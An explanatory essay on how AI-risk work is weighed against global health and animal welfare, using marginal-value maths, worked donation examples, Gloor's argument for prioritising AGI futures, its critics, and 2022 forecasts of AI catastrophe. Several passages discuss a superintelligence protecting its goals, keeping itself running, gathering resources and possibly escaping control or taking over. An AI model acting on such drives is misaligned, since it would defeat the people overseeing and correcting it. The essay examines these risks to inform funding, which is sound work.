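# How Work on AI Risk Is Compared with Other Causes, and Whether There Is a Best Split

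## What an optimal allocation would be

Cause prioritisation means comparing broad problems by how much good extra money or work would do in each. People who do this call each problem a cause area, and the usual ones are global health, animal welfare, biosecurity and the risks of advanced AI. Much of the writing on the subject comes from effective altruism, a movement of donors, researchers and philosophers who try to work out where limited resources do the most good.

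In these comparisons, AI matters mainly as a source of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of the future's potential value. AI-risk research is technical and policy work meant to make catastrophe from advanced AI less likely or less bad. People disagree about whether this work deserves more money and labour than malaria nets or campaigns against battery cages, and if so, how much more.

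Someone dividing a fixed budget among several cause areas has no common unit for comparing them. Davis, in *Introducing Rethink Priorities’ Cross-Cause Prioritization Series*, puts the cost of saving a life through the Against Malaria Foundation at $3,000 to $5,000. GiveWell makes such estimates for health charities and Animal Charity Evaluators makes similar ones for animal charities, but Davis knows of no comparable group that compares the two fields with each other, let alone with AI risk. Anyone who weighs saving a child's life against freeing a hen from its cage, or against slightly reducing the probability of extinction, is using an exchange rate, whether or not they state it. The scoring table in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, treats a 0.01% cut in extinction risk as equal to saving 10 million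 years of healthy life every year. 80,000 Hours describes such trade-offs as extremely uncertain and the table as partly out of date.

### The equal-margins condition

Suppose, for now, that someone has settled the exchange rate. Let x_i be the total spent on cause i, and V_i(x_i) the good that this spending does. The best division of a budget B is the one that makes

V_1(x_1) + V_2(x_2) + … + V_n(x_n)

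as large as possible, subject to x_1 + x_2 + … + x_n = B, with no x_i below zero.

The solution depends on the slope of each curve, which is the cause's marginal value, or the good done by the next dollar rather than the average good per dollar so far. In most causes the slope falls as spending rises, because people take the best opportunities first. Economists call this diminishing returns. At the optimum, every cause that receives money has the same marginal value, and every cause that receives none has a marginal value no higher than that. If a dollar did more good in health than in animal welfare, moving a dollar from animal welfare to health would raise the total, so the original division could not have been the best one.

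The shared marginal value, usually written λ, is the good done by the last dollar of the budget. Large funders approximate it with a funding bar, the lowest cost-effectiveness at which they will still make a grant. Equal marginal values guarantee the best division only if returns diminish in every cause. With increasing returns, they can occur at the worst division. Adding up the V_i also assumes that progress in one cause does not change the value of a dollar in another.

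Since nobody knows in advance what a grant will do, V_i has to be an expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. On this measure, a 10% chance of solving a whole problem counts the same as solving a tenth of it for certain. A cautious donor might prefer the certain tenth. Snowden (2019) argues in *Should we give to more than one charity?* that donors should not be cautious in this way when other people's welfare is at stake, and should maximise the expected total. This position is contested, and much of the case for AI-risk research depends on it, because the research makes small changes to the probability of enormous losses.

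### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Nobody has the curves V_i for whole cause areas. Around 2013 Holden Karnofsky, then at GiveWell Labs, the forerunner of the funder now called Coefficient Giving, began to judge causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness instead. According to the EA Forum's history of the idea, the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt turned those words into a formula in late 2014:

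good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The ratios are, in order, scale (also called importance), tractability and neglectedness. Multiplying them cancels the middle terms and leaves marginal value. In a talk, Cotton-Barratt (2016) conceded that splitting marginal value this way is mathematically trivial, but defended it on the grounds that people find the separate factors easier to measure and interpret than marginal value itself.

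Suppose the world spends $20M a year on a disease, solving 1% of the problem is worth 10,000 years of healthy life, and a 1% increase in spending solves 0.1% of it. That increase costs $200,000 and yields 1,000 healthy years, or $200 per healthy year. If the world already spent $200M and nothing else changed, each healthy year would cost $2,000. Neglectedness matters only because it determines how far along the curve of returns to spending a cause already is.

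80,000 Hours converts each ratio into a score, with every two points representing a factor of ten, then adds the scores. Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* reports that the 2016 scores put AI risk more than a thousand times above health in developing countries. 80,000 Hours does not take gaps that large at face value, and doubts that any problem is really 10,000 times more pressing than another. It treats a difference of four points, a factor of a hundred, as reasonable grounds for confidence and considers three or less a close call.

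The formula goes wrong when the last 1% of a solution provides nearly all its value, because good done per percentage point solved then means very little. *Against neglectedness*, an essay criticising 80,000 Hours' method, calls these "clustered value problems". Its examples include a new vaccine, the elimination of a disease, and friendly AI, if any remaining flaw in the design would be fatal. Diminishing returns also disappear if the job takes a fixed number of hours, since each hour is then worth as much as any other, however crowded the field.

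The threshold objection is strongest for a project with a known target, where a donor should directly estimate the cost of reaching it instead of using the formula. When a problem's difficulty is unknown, Cotton-Barratt argues in an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the expected benefits of working on it often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources. Suppose the total cost of a solution is equally likely to fall between $1M and $10M, between $10M and $100M, or between $100M and $1B, and is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale within each band. Raising total spending from $10M to $20M then adds about ten percentage points to the chance of success. Raising it from $100M to $200M adds the same amount but costs ten times as much, so additional spending has diminishing returns.

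The more common error is to treat the average return on past spending as the return on the next dollar. A programme with a good record may have used up the opportunities that produced it. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* reports that expanding childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa in the 2000s would have saved a life for about $300 in today's money, while the cheapest life-saving programmes now cost about $3,000 per life. Judging health spending by the first figure would overstate the value of the next dollar tenfold. Cotton-Barratt adds that if one research grant doesn't lead to a discovery, a later one probably will. The benefit of funding the research now is therefore that the discovery comes sooner, and crediting the grant with the whole discovery overstates that benefit.

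A cause's score also depends on where estimators draw its boundaries. Lizka Vaintrob's *ITN 201* describes a "cause-stuffing pump", which exploits many estimators' assumption that tractability rarely varies by more than a factor of a hundred between problems. Someone can widen a cause to include neighbouring problems that are neglected, intractable and a thousand times as important, divide the tractability by a hundred, and get a score ten times higher, even though the money would go to the same place. AI causes are vulnerable to this because their boundaries are vague. Vaintrob's example is "preparing for the intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. The score rises sharply if success includes an ideal division of the resources of outer space, which nobody has a plan to achieve.

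### A worked example

Assuming logarithmic returns makes the optimum easy to compute, and there is some reason to assume them. Cotton-Barratt proposes, as a first approximation, that returns are logarithmic in any field made up of many dissimilar problems, and cites drug approvals in the United States, which rose at a roughly constant rate while research spending grew exponentially. Under this rule, each doubling of a cause's funding does the same amount of good. The approximation fails at the beginning and end of a field. One study that Cotton-Barratt cites found that returns in young fields are closer to the square root of funding, so quadrupling the funding halves the marginal value instead of cutting it to a quarter, as it would with logarithmic returns.

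Suppose the value of spending a total of x_i million dollars on cause i is V_i = w_i ln(x_i), where the weight w_i combines scale and tractability. The marginal value is then w_i/x_i. The weights are 6 for AI risk, 3 for global health and 1 for animal welfare. Other people already spend $20M on AI risk, $60M on global health and $20M on animal welfare, and a donor has another $100M to give. All the figures are invented.

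| Cause | Others spend | Weight | Value of the next $1M | Best gift | Best gift if the AI weight is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk | $20M | 6 | 0.30 | $100M | $66M |
| Global health | $60M | 3 | 0.05 | $0 | $26M |
| Animal welfare | $20M | 1 | 0.05 | $0 | $9M |

Including the donor's money, the three causes have $200M in total. For an extra million to do the same good in each cause, the totals must be proportional to the weights, which means $120M for AI risk, $60M for health and $20M for animals. Health and animals already have those amounts, so the donor's whole $100M goes to AI risk. The first million of it does 0.30 units of good and the last does 0.05, the same as a million would do in either of the other causes.

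The donor's best gift goes entirely to one cause, even though the best division for the world covers three, because the donor is filling a gap that other funders have left. If other funders had already brought AI risk up to $120M, the same donor with the same weights should give $60M, $30M and $10M to the three causes.

If the AI weight is halved to 3, a million dollars in AI risk starts out worth 0.15, still three times the alternatives. The first $40M therefore goes to AI risk, which raises its total to $60M, the same as health's. At that point another million is worth the same in all three causes, so the remaining $60M is divided in the ratio 3:3:1. The gifts come to about $66M, $26M and $9M (the extra million is due to rounding). The only thing that changed is the AI weight, which represents how much the donor thinks averting AI catastrophe matters and how far money can help.

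Getting that number wrong by a factor of two makes little difference. A donor who gives everything to AI risk when the right weight was 3, half the original, still achieves about 93% of the good that the best division would have done. If the right weight was 0.6, a tenth of the original, the same gift achieves only about a third. Disagreements over AI risk often involve a factor of ten or more. Under logarithmic returns, a cause that starts a thousand times ahead, as AI risk did in the 2016 scores, would stay ahead until its funding had grown a thousandfold.

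### The world, the funder and the individual

"How much should go to AI risk?" can be a question about everyone's money, one foundation's grants, or one person's savings or working life. The answers differ even among people who agree on every fact.

The optimal allocation for the world as a whole is the total each cause should receive, which in the example is $120M, $60M and $20M. Cotton-Barratt (2016) calls how much a cause should receive in all its absolute priority, and how much an extra unit would help its marginal priority. Climate change may rank very high on the first measure and well down on the second, because so many people already work on it. One commenter on *Effective altruism and free riding* suggests starting from the ideal allocation for the whole world, taking everyone's values into account, and then looking for whatever falls furthest short of it. With the figures above,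 this method leads to AI risk, as does comparing how much an extra dollar would help each cause.

A large funder's early grants to a cause use up the best opportunities, so its later grants there do less good. This is the usual reason for a foundation to support several causes. A large funder also has to guess how other funders will respond. In the example, their spending stayed fixed, but if other donors to AI risk withdrew $20M because of the $100M gift, $20M of the gift would in effect go to whatever they funded instead.

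A small donor has no such effect. *The one charity theorem* shows why in a few lines of calculus. A small gift covers so short a stretch of each curve that the curve is practically straight, so the best plan is to give everything to the cause with the steepest line. Uncertainty about which line is steepest makes no difference, because the expected value already includes it. The economist Steven Landsburg made the case in 1997, and as Econlib (2008) summarises it, only someone both extremely wealthy and extremely generous could give enough to make the most important cause the second most important. In the example with the AI weight at 3, anyone with less than $40M should still give it all to AI risk. The theorem fails when a gift is large relative to the charity, or when a modest gift would reach a known threshold. Snowden also concludes that the best reasons for splitting donations apply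 to big grant-making institutions and seldom to ordinary donors.

Labour is different again, because people are less interchangeable than dollars. 80,000 Hours estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median. It allows up to four points for personal fit, which is a factor of 100, the same difference it needs before it feels confident about ranking two causes. A gifted epidemiologist who would make a mediocre AI researcher can therefore work on malaria and donate to AI risk without inconsistency. Within a group, comparative advantage also matters. In Cotton-Barratt's example, Hermione Granger is better than Harry and Ron at every task, but she should do the research because neither of them can, while Harry can manage the potions. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* limits this advice to people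 who are closely coordinating to fill a limited number of posts. It suggests that everyone else should take whatever job does the most good at the margin.

### What has to be supplied first

The calculation needs three kinds of input. The first is a set of values that puts a healthy year, a hen's suffering and the survival of civilisation on one scale. People disagree about these values at least as much as about the facts, and the model built by the research organisation Rethink Priorities starts from that disagreement. The second is a set of probabilities, including the probability of AI catastrophe with and without further work. The third is the response curves, V_i, which show how much each extra dollar changes those probabilities.

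The response curves get the least attention and may be the weakest part. Global health has decades of trials to draw on. For AI risk, *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, a Future of Life Institute interview with Cotton-Barratt from the late 2010s, describes the researcher Max Dalton's attempt to model how money and staff turn into progress on safety problems. The model suited technical work with clear feedback and was much harder to apply to strategy and ethics. Another difficulty was that nobody knew when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks, would arrive, or what it would be built on. Money spent making one kind of system safe might be wasted if AGI turned out to be another kind.

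Theorists speak of deep uncertainty when people cannot agree on, or justify, the probabilities, the possible outcomes or how to value them. The formula can handle ordinary uncertainty, since a known 10% chance is entered as 0.1. Under deep uncertainty there is no agreed or justified number to enter, but a donor must still spend the money or hold it back. Davis argues that a donor who refuses to model these things is making implicit choices about them anyway, and that explicit ones are easier to check. But writing a weight down does not show that it is right. With the invented figures above, the formula gives AI risk the whole $100M if the donor sets the AI weight at 6. If the donor sets it at 0.6, the formula gives AI risk about $6M, health $70M and animals $23M.

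## The argument that our influence depends on whether AGI is built

The AI weight in that example was invented, yet it determines nearly all of the result. Lukas Gloor gave a reason for making it very large in *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016, revised until 2019), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with preventing suffering on a vast scale. Gloor argues that if AGI never arrives, whatever altruists achieve now will matter little in the long run. If it does arrive, its goals could shape the universe for millions of years, and people alive today may be able to influence those goals. He concludes that altruists should focus on futures with AGI, even if those futures are not the most likely.

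### The premises

The argument starts from Gloor's estimate that the chance of machines surpassing human intelligence this century is above 15%, even on "highly conservative assumptions". He cites a survey of the hundred most-cited AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050. He adds that if nobody works out how to design a general intelligence, engineers might still copy the computations of a human brain onto a computer. Anyone who is sure that AGI will never be built must therefore be sure that both routes will fail.

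He thinks that without AGI, altruists' impact is "capped", and the good they do in the coming decade will "dilute" as societies and their institutions change or collapse. The first claim is about how much the future could contain, and the second is about how long anyone's influence on it lasts.

With AGI, both limits might disappear. A system that pursues a goal has a reason to protect that goal, because it would judge any replacement a failure by its current one. It also has reasons to keep itself running and to gather resources, nearly all of which lie beyond Earth. Gloor infers that a superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than human experts in virtually every respect, would probably settle space and might stay in control for millions or even billions of years. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that the resources of our galactic supercluster could simulate 10^29 humans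 per second.

The remaining premise is that present action can affect such a system, and the evidence for this is thin. The physicist Leó Szilárd lobbied for precautions around nuclear bombs well before anyone had built one. The founders of the League of Nations failed to prevent the next war, but their work shaped the charter of the United Nations. Gloor draws only a qualitative conclusion from such cases, that preparing for a disruptive technology is "far from hopeless".

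His recommendation is also milder than his title suggests. He thinks altruists should choose their work by its effect on futures that superintelligent AI controls, but they need not all do technical research. His tentative suggestions include spreading concern for suffering, animals and "weird" minds, particularly among people likely to set an AI's goals.

Brian Tomasik, another writer on reducing suffering, had discussed many of the same points in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014). He gave human-level AI about a 75% chance of arriving within roughly 300 years, barring major disasters, and expected AI to determine the galaxy's long-term future. He did not think this automatically made AI the top priority, since other technologies or social forces might arrive sooner and deserve more attention.

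Tomasik also discusses a smaller argument with the same structure. Cotton-Barratt and the philosopher Toby Ord had suggested concentrating on a "hard takeoff", in which AI becomes superintelligent very quickly, even if a gradual transition is likelier. Society would then have the least warning and the fewest people working on the problem, so each of them would matter more. Tomasik calls this reasonable, but he warns that the scenario may be too improbable, and that studying likely futures teaches people more about what else they could do. Estimates of what an action would be worth in a given scenario also become useless if the scenario was misconceived. He gives the example of medieval philosophers who ranked acts of worship by their likely payoff, and says they would have done better to ask whether God existed.

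### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Let p be the probability of AGI, V1 the expected value of the future if it arrives, and V0 the expected value if it never does. The expected value of the future is then

p·V1 + (1 − p)·V0

A donor can try to raise this total by changing the probability of AGI, by improving the future that contains it, or by improving the future that lacks it. For small changes, the gains are:

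- Δp·(V1 − V0) from changing the probability
- p·ΔV1 from improving how AGI goes
- (1 − p)·ΔV0 from improving a future without AGI

Gloor compares the last two. The argument does not depend on V1 − V0, the value of AGI existing rather than never existing, though discussions of AI often shift from one comparison to the other. Suppose a future with AGI is worth 100, a future without it is worth 40, and a research programme would raise the 100 to 101. The existence of AGI is then worth 60, which is a reason to build it, and the programme is worth 1 if AGI comes. If the future without AGI were worth 160 instead, there would be reason to prevent AGI, but the programme would still be worth 1 if AGI came.

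### Whether it would be better for AGI to exist

V1 − V0 matters a great deal to anyone who wants to hasten, delay or prevent AGI, and people who agree that AI is dangerous disagree about whether the difference is positive or negative.

Some AI-safety researchers hold that superintelligence is necessary for a very good future but far from sufficient. They think humans who never built it might still slowly settle many stars, but would miss most of what minds could discover or enjoy, and might eventually be overpowered by better-equipped aliens. Yet the same researchers expect a superintelligence built with current methods to destroy nearly everything of value. If, to use invented numbers, a superintelligence with good goals is worth 100, a future without one is worth 10, and a superintelligence with bad goals is worth 0, then building it beats never building it when the chance of good goals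 is above 10%. But if waiting would raise that chance from 20% to 50%, building it later is worth 50 and building it now only 20, so someone can want superintelligence very much and still want to postpone it.

People who give most weight to suffering would say that 0 is too high for the bad case. Gloor writes that if an AI's values go wrong, the best remaining hope is that the machinery it spreads through space cannot feel anything. Otherwise, the AI's workers and the creatures in its simulations might suffer. Sotala and Gloor (2017) discuss both the astronomical suffering a superintelligence might prevent and the suffering it might cause.

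It is also unclear whether human control of AI would lead to less suffering. Tomasik tallied possible suffering in units he admitted were made up. He assigned 80 units to an uncontrolled AI for painful experiments and only 60 to a human-guided one, because humans have some empathy. He then assigned the human-guided AI another 100 for simulations that people might run for their own sake, some of which could contain horrific experiences. His first guess slightly favoured human control, with what he called "huge error bars".

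The dispute over delay depends on what a future under uncontrolled AI would be worth. Defenders of delay usually argue that because the future is so long, even a small cut in existential risk outweighs a few years' postponement. Critics reply that an asteroid strike could end civilisation, whereas an AI takeover might leave a civilisation of AIs running. A utilitarian who counts everyone's welfare equally would need an argument for giving that civilisation no value. Defenders answer that the AIs might not be conscious, or might care about nothing that humans value. Critics also object that delay would deprive people alive today of the medical advances that AGI might bring.

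The critics are right that assigning zero value to a future controlled by AIs needs an argument. But not knowing what AIs would value is a reason to find out before giving them control, because that control may be impossible to take back. The delay would be just as irreversible, though, for people who die during it.

Others think a future without AGI could be much better than Gloor supposes. In *Close the Gates*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023) argues that we should choose not to develop superhuman general-purpose AI. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his longer case, he adds "at least for a while" and proposes building many other kinds of AI as tools under human control. If such tools could deliver most of the benefits, V0 would be high.

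*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) argues for a lower V1. It criticises, among other things, the proposal to accept worse climate change now in the hope that superintelligence will repair it later. It objects partly that such a system was not close enough, but newer evidence can overturn that judgement. It also questions whether superintelligence could bring the benefits its advocates expect, and that doubt would lower V1 whenever AGI arrived.

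### Comparing the two scenarios

A donor deciding where to direct the next dollar can leave V1 − V0 aside and compare

p·S1·d1 against (1 − p)·S0·d0

S1 stands for the stakes if AGI arrives, meaning the difference between a good and a bad outcome, and S0 for the stakes if it does not. The share of those stakes that an extra dollar secures is d1 with AGI and d0 without it. In terms of the earlier formula, d combines tractability with neglectedness. Dividing one side by the other gives

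[p ÷ (1 − p)] × [S1 ÷ S0] × [d1 ÷ d0]

The table shows how the result changes with the other assumptions when p is 15%, Gloor's conservative figure, and the stakes are 1,000 times larger with AGI. Apart from the 15%, the inputs are illustrative.

| Probability of AGI | Stakes with AGI ÷ stakes without | Share per dollar with AGI ÷ share without | Result for AGI scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1,000 | 1 | Win by about 176 to 1 |
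| 15% | 1,000 | 1/176 | About level |
| 15% | 1,000 | 1/1,000 | Lose by about 6 to 1 |
| 15% | 1 | 1 | Lose by about 6 to 1 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 1/1,000 | Win by 9 to 1 |

If a dollar secures the same share of the stakes whether or not AGI is built, AGI scenarios come out far ahead even though they are less likely. If it secures a share 1,000 times smaller in AGI scenarios, that cancels their advantage in stakes and leaves only the odds of 15 to 85, which favor the scenarios without AGI. The argument therefore depends on tractability. Gloor gives a number for p and several reasons to think S1 is enormous, but he doesn't estimate d1, which could be very small even if S1 is very large.

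Some arguments suggest that d1 is low. Tomasik guessed that making AGI safe would take at least thousands of researchers and hundreds of thousands of programmers. If so, one donor would contribute little to the result. He also reports Bostrom's view that if AI develops slowly, later and better solutions will make most early preparation obsolete. Ord calls this weakness of early research "nearsightedness".

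Early work can last, however. Tomasik observes that computer scientists proved limits on the efficiency of important algorithms decades ago, and those limits still hold. Unfortunately, the *Terminator* films still influence almost every popular discussion of AI risk. Each newcomer to a small field can also take on a larger share of the work. The example requires an estimate of d1 that is accurate to within a factor of 176, and these points do not provide one.

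### Whether influence fades without AGI

Gloor's own examples are in tension with the claim that achievements dilute unless AGI preserves them. He uses the US Constitution and the United Nations to show that people can shape the distant future through institutions, and neither needed AGI. Magnus Vinding, who also works on reducing suffering, makes a similar point about ideas. In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he argues that Christianity, Islam, communism and liberalism seem to have mattered at least as much as the important technologies of the past.

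The reply is that centuries are short compared with millions of years. If an institution lost half of its founders' influence every 200 years, about a thousandth would remain after 2,000 years and effectively nothing after a million. The Constitution shows that d0 is above zero for a few hundred years, but it does not show that d0 stays above zero for millions.

Vinding's challenge to the stakes is more serious. He argues that humans with advanced tools could also settle space and fill it with as much happiness or suffering as a rogue AI would. The ratio S1/S0 might then be close to 1, in which case non-AGI scenarios would outweigh AGI scenarios by about 6 to 1 even if both were equally tractable. Gloor replies in a footnote that AI would expand faster and more efficiently. Vinding expects both kinds of expansion to approach the best possible method fairly soon by cosmic standards. That seems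 right, because a lead of a few thousand years matters little over a billion years.

But humans who settled galaxies with near-perfect software would very probably have built AGI first, so their future belongs on the AGI side of the comparison. Counting it there raises p and leaves less at stake on the other side. Vinding's objection is strongest against a narrower picture, in which a single system takes over the world and keeps one goal forever. His complaint that Gloor switches between this picture and the much broader idea of a future in which AI is the dominant force is partly fair.

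Vinding breaks the narrow picture into eight steps and multiplies their conditional probabilities to show how quickly its probability can fall. The product is about 0.77 with numbers meant to represent Gloor's confidence, and about 0.00000004 with numbers nearer Vinding's own. Giving each step 50% yields 0.004, and giving each 75% yields 0.1. Vinding calls the figures more or less random but thinks that even 0.1 would not justify letting AI scenarios dominate.

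That conclusion does not follow from the probabilities alone. If the stakes are 1,000 times larger with AGI and tractability is equal, work on AGI scenarios has about 111 times the expected value of work on the others at a probability of 0.1, and about 4 times at 0.004. At 0.00000004, work on the other scenarios has about 25,000 times the expected value. To use the middle probabilities against Gloor, Vinding also needs his claim that the stakes are similar without AGI, or some reason to think AGI scenarios are harder to influence. He offers one such reason, which is that actions that help across many outcomes of middling value may do more expected good than actions aimed at a few extreme ones.

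### Whether an AGI's goals would last

The large S1 also assumes that an AGI would keep whatever goals people managed to give it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman provide the most direct support for this in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*. They argue that AGI would make it technologically feasible to preserve detailed specifications of values perfectly, and to build institutions that competently pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

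*Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?*, an essay on the EA Forum, illustrates this with the US Supreme Court, which has to guess what the framers of the Constitution would have wanted. An AGI-based court could, in effect, ask Madison and Hamilton. Because the AGI would also enforce the answer, such a constitution could operate indefinitely. The essay adds that death has always limited how long any set of values stays in power, and that immortality would remove that limit.

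Locking in values could be feasible but still unlikely. In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Tomasik agrees that goal-directed agents have a strong incentive to stop their goals from drifting, but thinks this is very difficult in complicated and chaotic systems. Values might also drift so far before anyone locked them in that the lasting values would have little to do with what people want today. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Vinding cites, expects competition to shift the values of AIs even if each AI protects its own.

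The argument still holds under a good deal of this doubt. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that an AGI's goals would last, and that the stakes are otherwise the same as without AGI. The expected stakes ratio then falls from 1,000 to about 11. With equal tractability, AGI scenarios still come out ahead, but by less than 2 to 1, which leaves little room for d1 to fall short.

### Work that pays off either way

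Some work helps in both scenarios, though the formula treats them as competing. The philosopher Peter Singer, writing in Common Dreams (2021), advises people who want to reduce extinction risk to favour means that also benefit people alive now and in the near future. He thinks that if this is a pivotal time in history, helping people out of poverty and into school is about as good a way as nearly any other to improve history's course. Vinding similarly argues for encouraging concern about suffering and neglected beings, because he expects such concern to matter whether humans or AIs settle space.

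How much this helps depends again on tractability. If the stakes are 1 without AGI and 1,000 with it, and p stays at 15%, a specialised AI project that works only if AGI arrives scores 0.15 × 1,000, or 150. A broad project might secure the same share of the stakes without AGI and a tenth of that share with it. It would score about 16, with 15 from the AGI scenario and 0.85 from the scenario without AGI. To beat the specialised project, it would need to be more than 99% as effective in the AGI scenario. If the specialised project secures 1,000 times less than first assumed, however, its score drops to 0.15, and the broad project's 0.85 from the scenario without AGI would be enough to beat it.

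The disagreement is smaller in practice than it appears, because Gloor's suggestions are mostly about values too. He also warns that human values may have no effect on an AI's goals if researchers cannot find a way to put chosen values into it, a warning that applies equally to Vinding.

### When the effect might be harmful

Work on AGI could also make things worse, which would make d1 negative. This could happen through a near miss, in which designers get an AI's values almost right. Tomasik points out that an AI with random goals would have no particular reason to make human-like minds, but a near-miss AI might create enormous numbers of them, in conditions that drove them mad. Partial success at AI safety could therefore cause more suffering than complete failure.

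All reasoning about the long run faces uncertainty about whether effects are good or bad, but here we have an estimate. In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding reports that Tomasik gives a 52% probability that human-controlled AGI would involve less expected suffering than uncontrolled AGI. If the gain from being right is as large as the loss from being wrong, then for someone who cares only about suffering, the expected benefit of securing human control is 52% minus 48%, or 4%, of what it would be if human control were certain to reduce suffering. That cuts the 176 to 1 advantage to about 7 to 1.

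Such a person would benefit greatly from better information about the sign of control work. When Tomasik scored projects for people focused on suffering, he gave 10 out of 10 to research on whether controlled or uncontrolled AI would produce more of it, and only 4 out of 10 to work on AI control itself. He gave another 10 to designing AIs so that they would not spread suffering on a massive scale if they escaped control. A donor who also values human survival and happiness will usually find the sign of control work much clearer.

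### Other civilisations

The argument so far relies on the assumption that space will stay empty unless someone from Earth settles it. If aliens would settle the same regions anyway, preventing human extinction changes who uses the resources there but has little effect on whether anyone does.

Maxime Riché develops this objection in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025), using two hypotheses. The Civ-Saturation Hypothesis is that space-faring civilisations will claim most resources whether or not humanity creates one. The Civ-Similarity Hypothesis is that a civilisation from Earth would produce about as much value per unit of resources as the others. If both hold, increasing the chance that humanity reaches space has little long-term value compared with improving what it does there.

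An example with invented figures shows which kinds of work the objection affects. Suppose a region of space is worth 100 under an AGI with good goals, 0 under one with bad goals, and 50 under aliens, and that an AGI from Earth is equally likely to have good or bad goals.

| What the work achieves | Gain if the region would otherwise stay empty | Gain if aliens would otherwise settle it |
|---|---|---|
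| Gives good goals to an AGI that would have had bad ones | 100 | 100 |
| Prevents human extinction before AGI | 50 | 0 |
| Stops an AGI with bad goals from leaving Earth | 0 | 50 |

The objection therefore removes the long-term value of preventing extinction, but not the value of steering AGI. This strengthens Gloor's case relative to the case for work on nuclear war or engineered pandemics, although Riché notes that the ordinary reasons for preventing those catastrophes would remain. The objection also gives a reason for what he calls "Plan B" AI safety, such as giving early AI systems a preference against settling space. People could remove this preference once they had the systems under control.

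Writers disagree about how much weight the hypotheses deserve. Riché quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who thinks one could reasonably put 90% on another technologically capable species evolving on Earth if humans died out, and also 90% on aliens settling the systems that humans would have reached. If the two chances are independent and either replacement would do as well as humans, there is only a 1% chance that human extinction would leave space unused. Ord responds that humanity is more likely to be alone in the part of the universe it can affect, though he thinks other civilisations are plausible. Some estimates of how common such civilisations are support MacAskill's side. The view that one's choices are evidence about what exact copies of oneself elsewhere will choose may also support it.

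Similarity is harder to assess. Humans are more likely to share the values of their own descendants than those of aliens, which is a reason to prefer a future that began on Earth. Humans have extended moral concern to strangers and some animals, but they have also built factory farms. Anthony DiGiovanni, whom Riché quotes, says that we have a sample of only one species that might settle space.

### When AGI is likely

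Gloor built his argument to work even for readers who gave AGI a low probability. In 2025, Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* opened by saying there was "a serious chance" that AI far smarter than humans would arrive within the coming decade. Raising the probability of AGI from 15% to 90% multiplies its odds by 51. If the stakes are 1,000 times larger in AGI scenarios and tractability is 1,000 times lower, the two factors cancel and only the odds matter. Scenarios without AGI then outweigh AGI scenarios by about 6 to 1 at 15%, the two are equal at 50%, and AGI scenarios outweigh the others by 9 to 1 at 90%.

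A high p also makes the comparison less useful. When AGI was unlikely, "futures without AGI" could stand in for the rest of philanthropy. Once AGI is likely, malaria nets, cage-free campaigns and pandemic plans will mostly take effect in a world where AGI is on the way, and they need their own values of d for that world. A high p doesn't single out one kind of AI work either. Vinding, in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, observes that AI could come to dominate gradually, over many decades or even centuries, which would leave room for politics and institutions to shape the result. Forethought expects much faster change but also rejects the idea that everything depends on aligning AI with human aims, and wants preparation for a wide range of other developments.

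The evidence that raises p can also lower d1, because it attracts other funders. In 2014, Tomasik listed among the drawbacks of working on AI control that the topic might become "a massive area of investment". For a donor who accepted Gloor's argument at 15% and has since moved to 90%, the higher odds strengthen the case for AI-risk research 51-fold. But if returns are logarithmic and spending has grown a hundredfold, the next dollar does a hundredth as much good. The donor could then have only about half as much reason to give it to AI-risk research as before.

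## How forecasters' probabilities of AI catastrophe are compared

A donor who expects AGI still has to judge how likely it is to end in catastrophe. The best-known attempt to get that probability from forecasters is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that the tournament's 169 participants disagreed widely and barely converged. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about events a year or two away, mostly in politics and economics. The other 89 were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related threats.

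### The 2022 tournament

Participants refined their forecasts in teams over four stages and wrote out their reasons, with prizes for the best arguments. FRI could not wait until 2100 to pay people for accurate forecasts, so for dates after 2030 it used a method called reciprocal scoring. Each forecaster gave a probability and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and forecasters scored better the closer their predictions were to those groups' answers.

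FRI defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. Rose Hadshar and FRI, in their account of the AI results, give most of these median probabilities for 2100:

| Source of the risk | Who forecast it | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% |
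| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Any source | Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |
| Any source | All experts | 20% | 6% |

These figures are dated because participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The AI experts' medians also come from only about 30 people.

The ranking of causes depends on how severe a catastrophe is being forecast and on who is forecasting it. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill nearly everyone. They also thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction, whereas Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the existential risk from engineered pandemics at about 33 times the risk from nuclear war.

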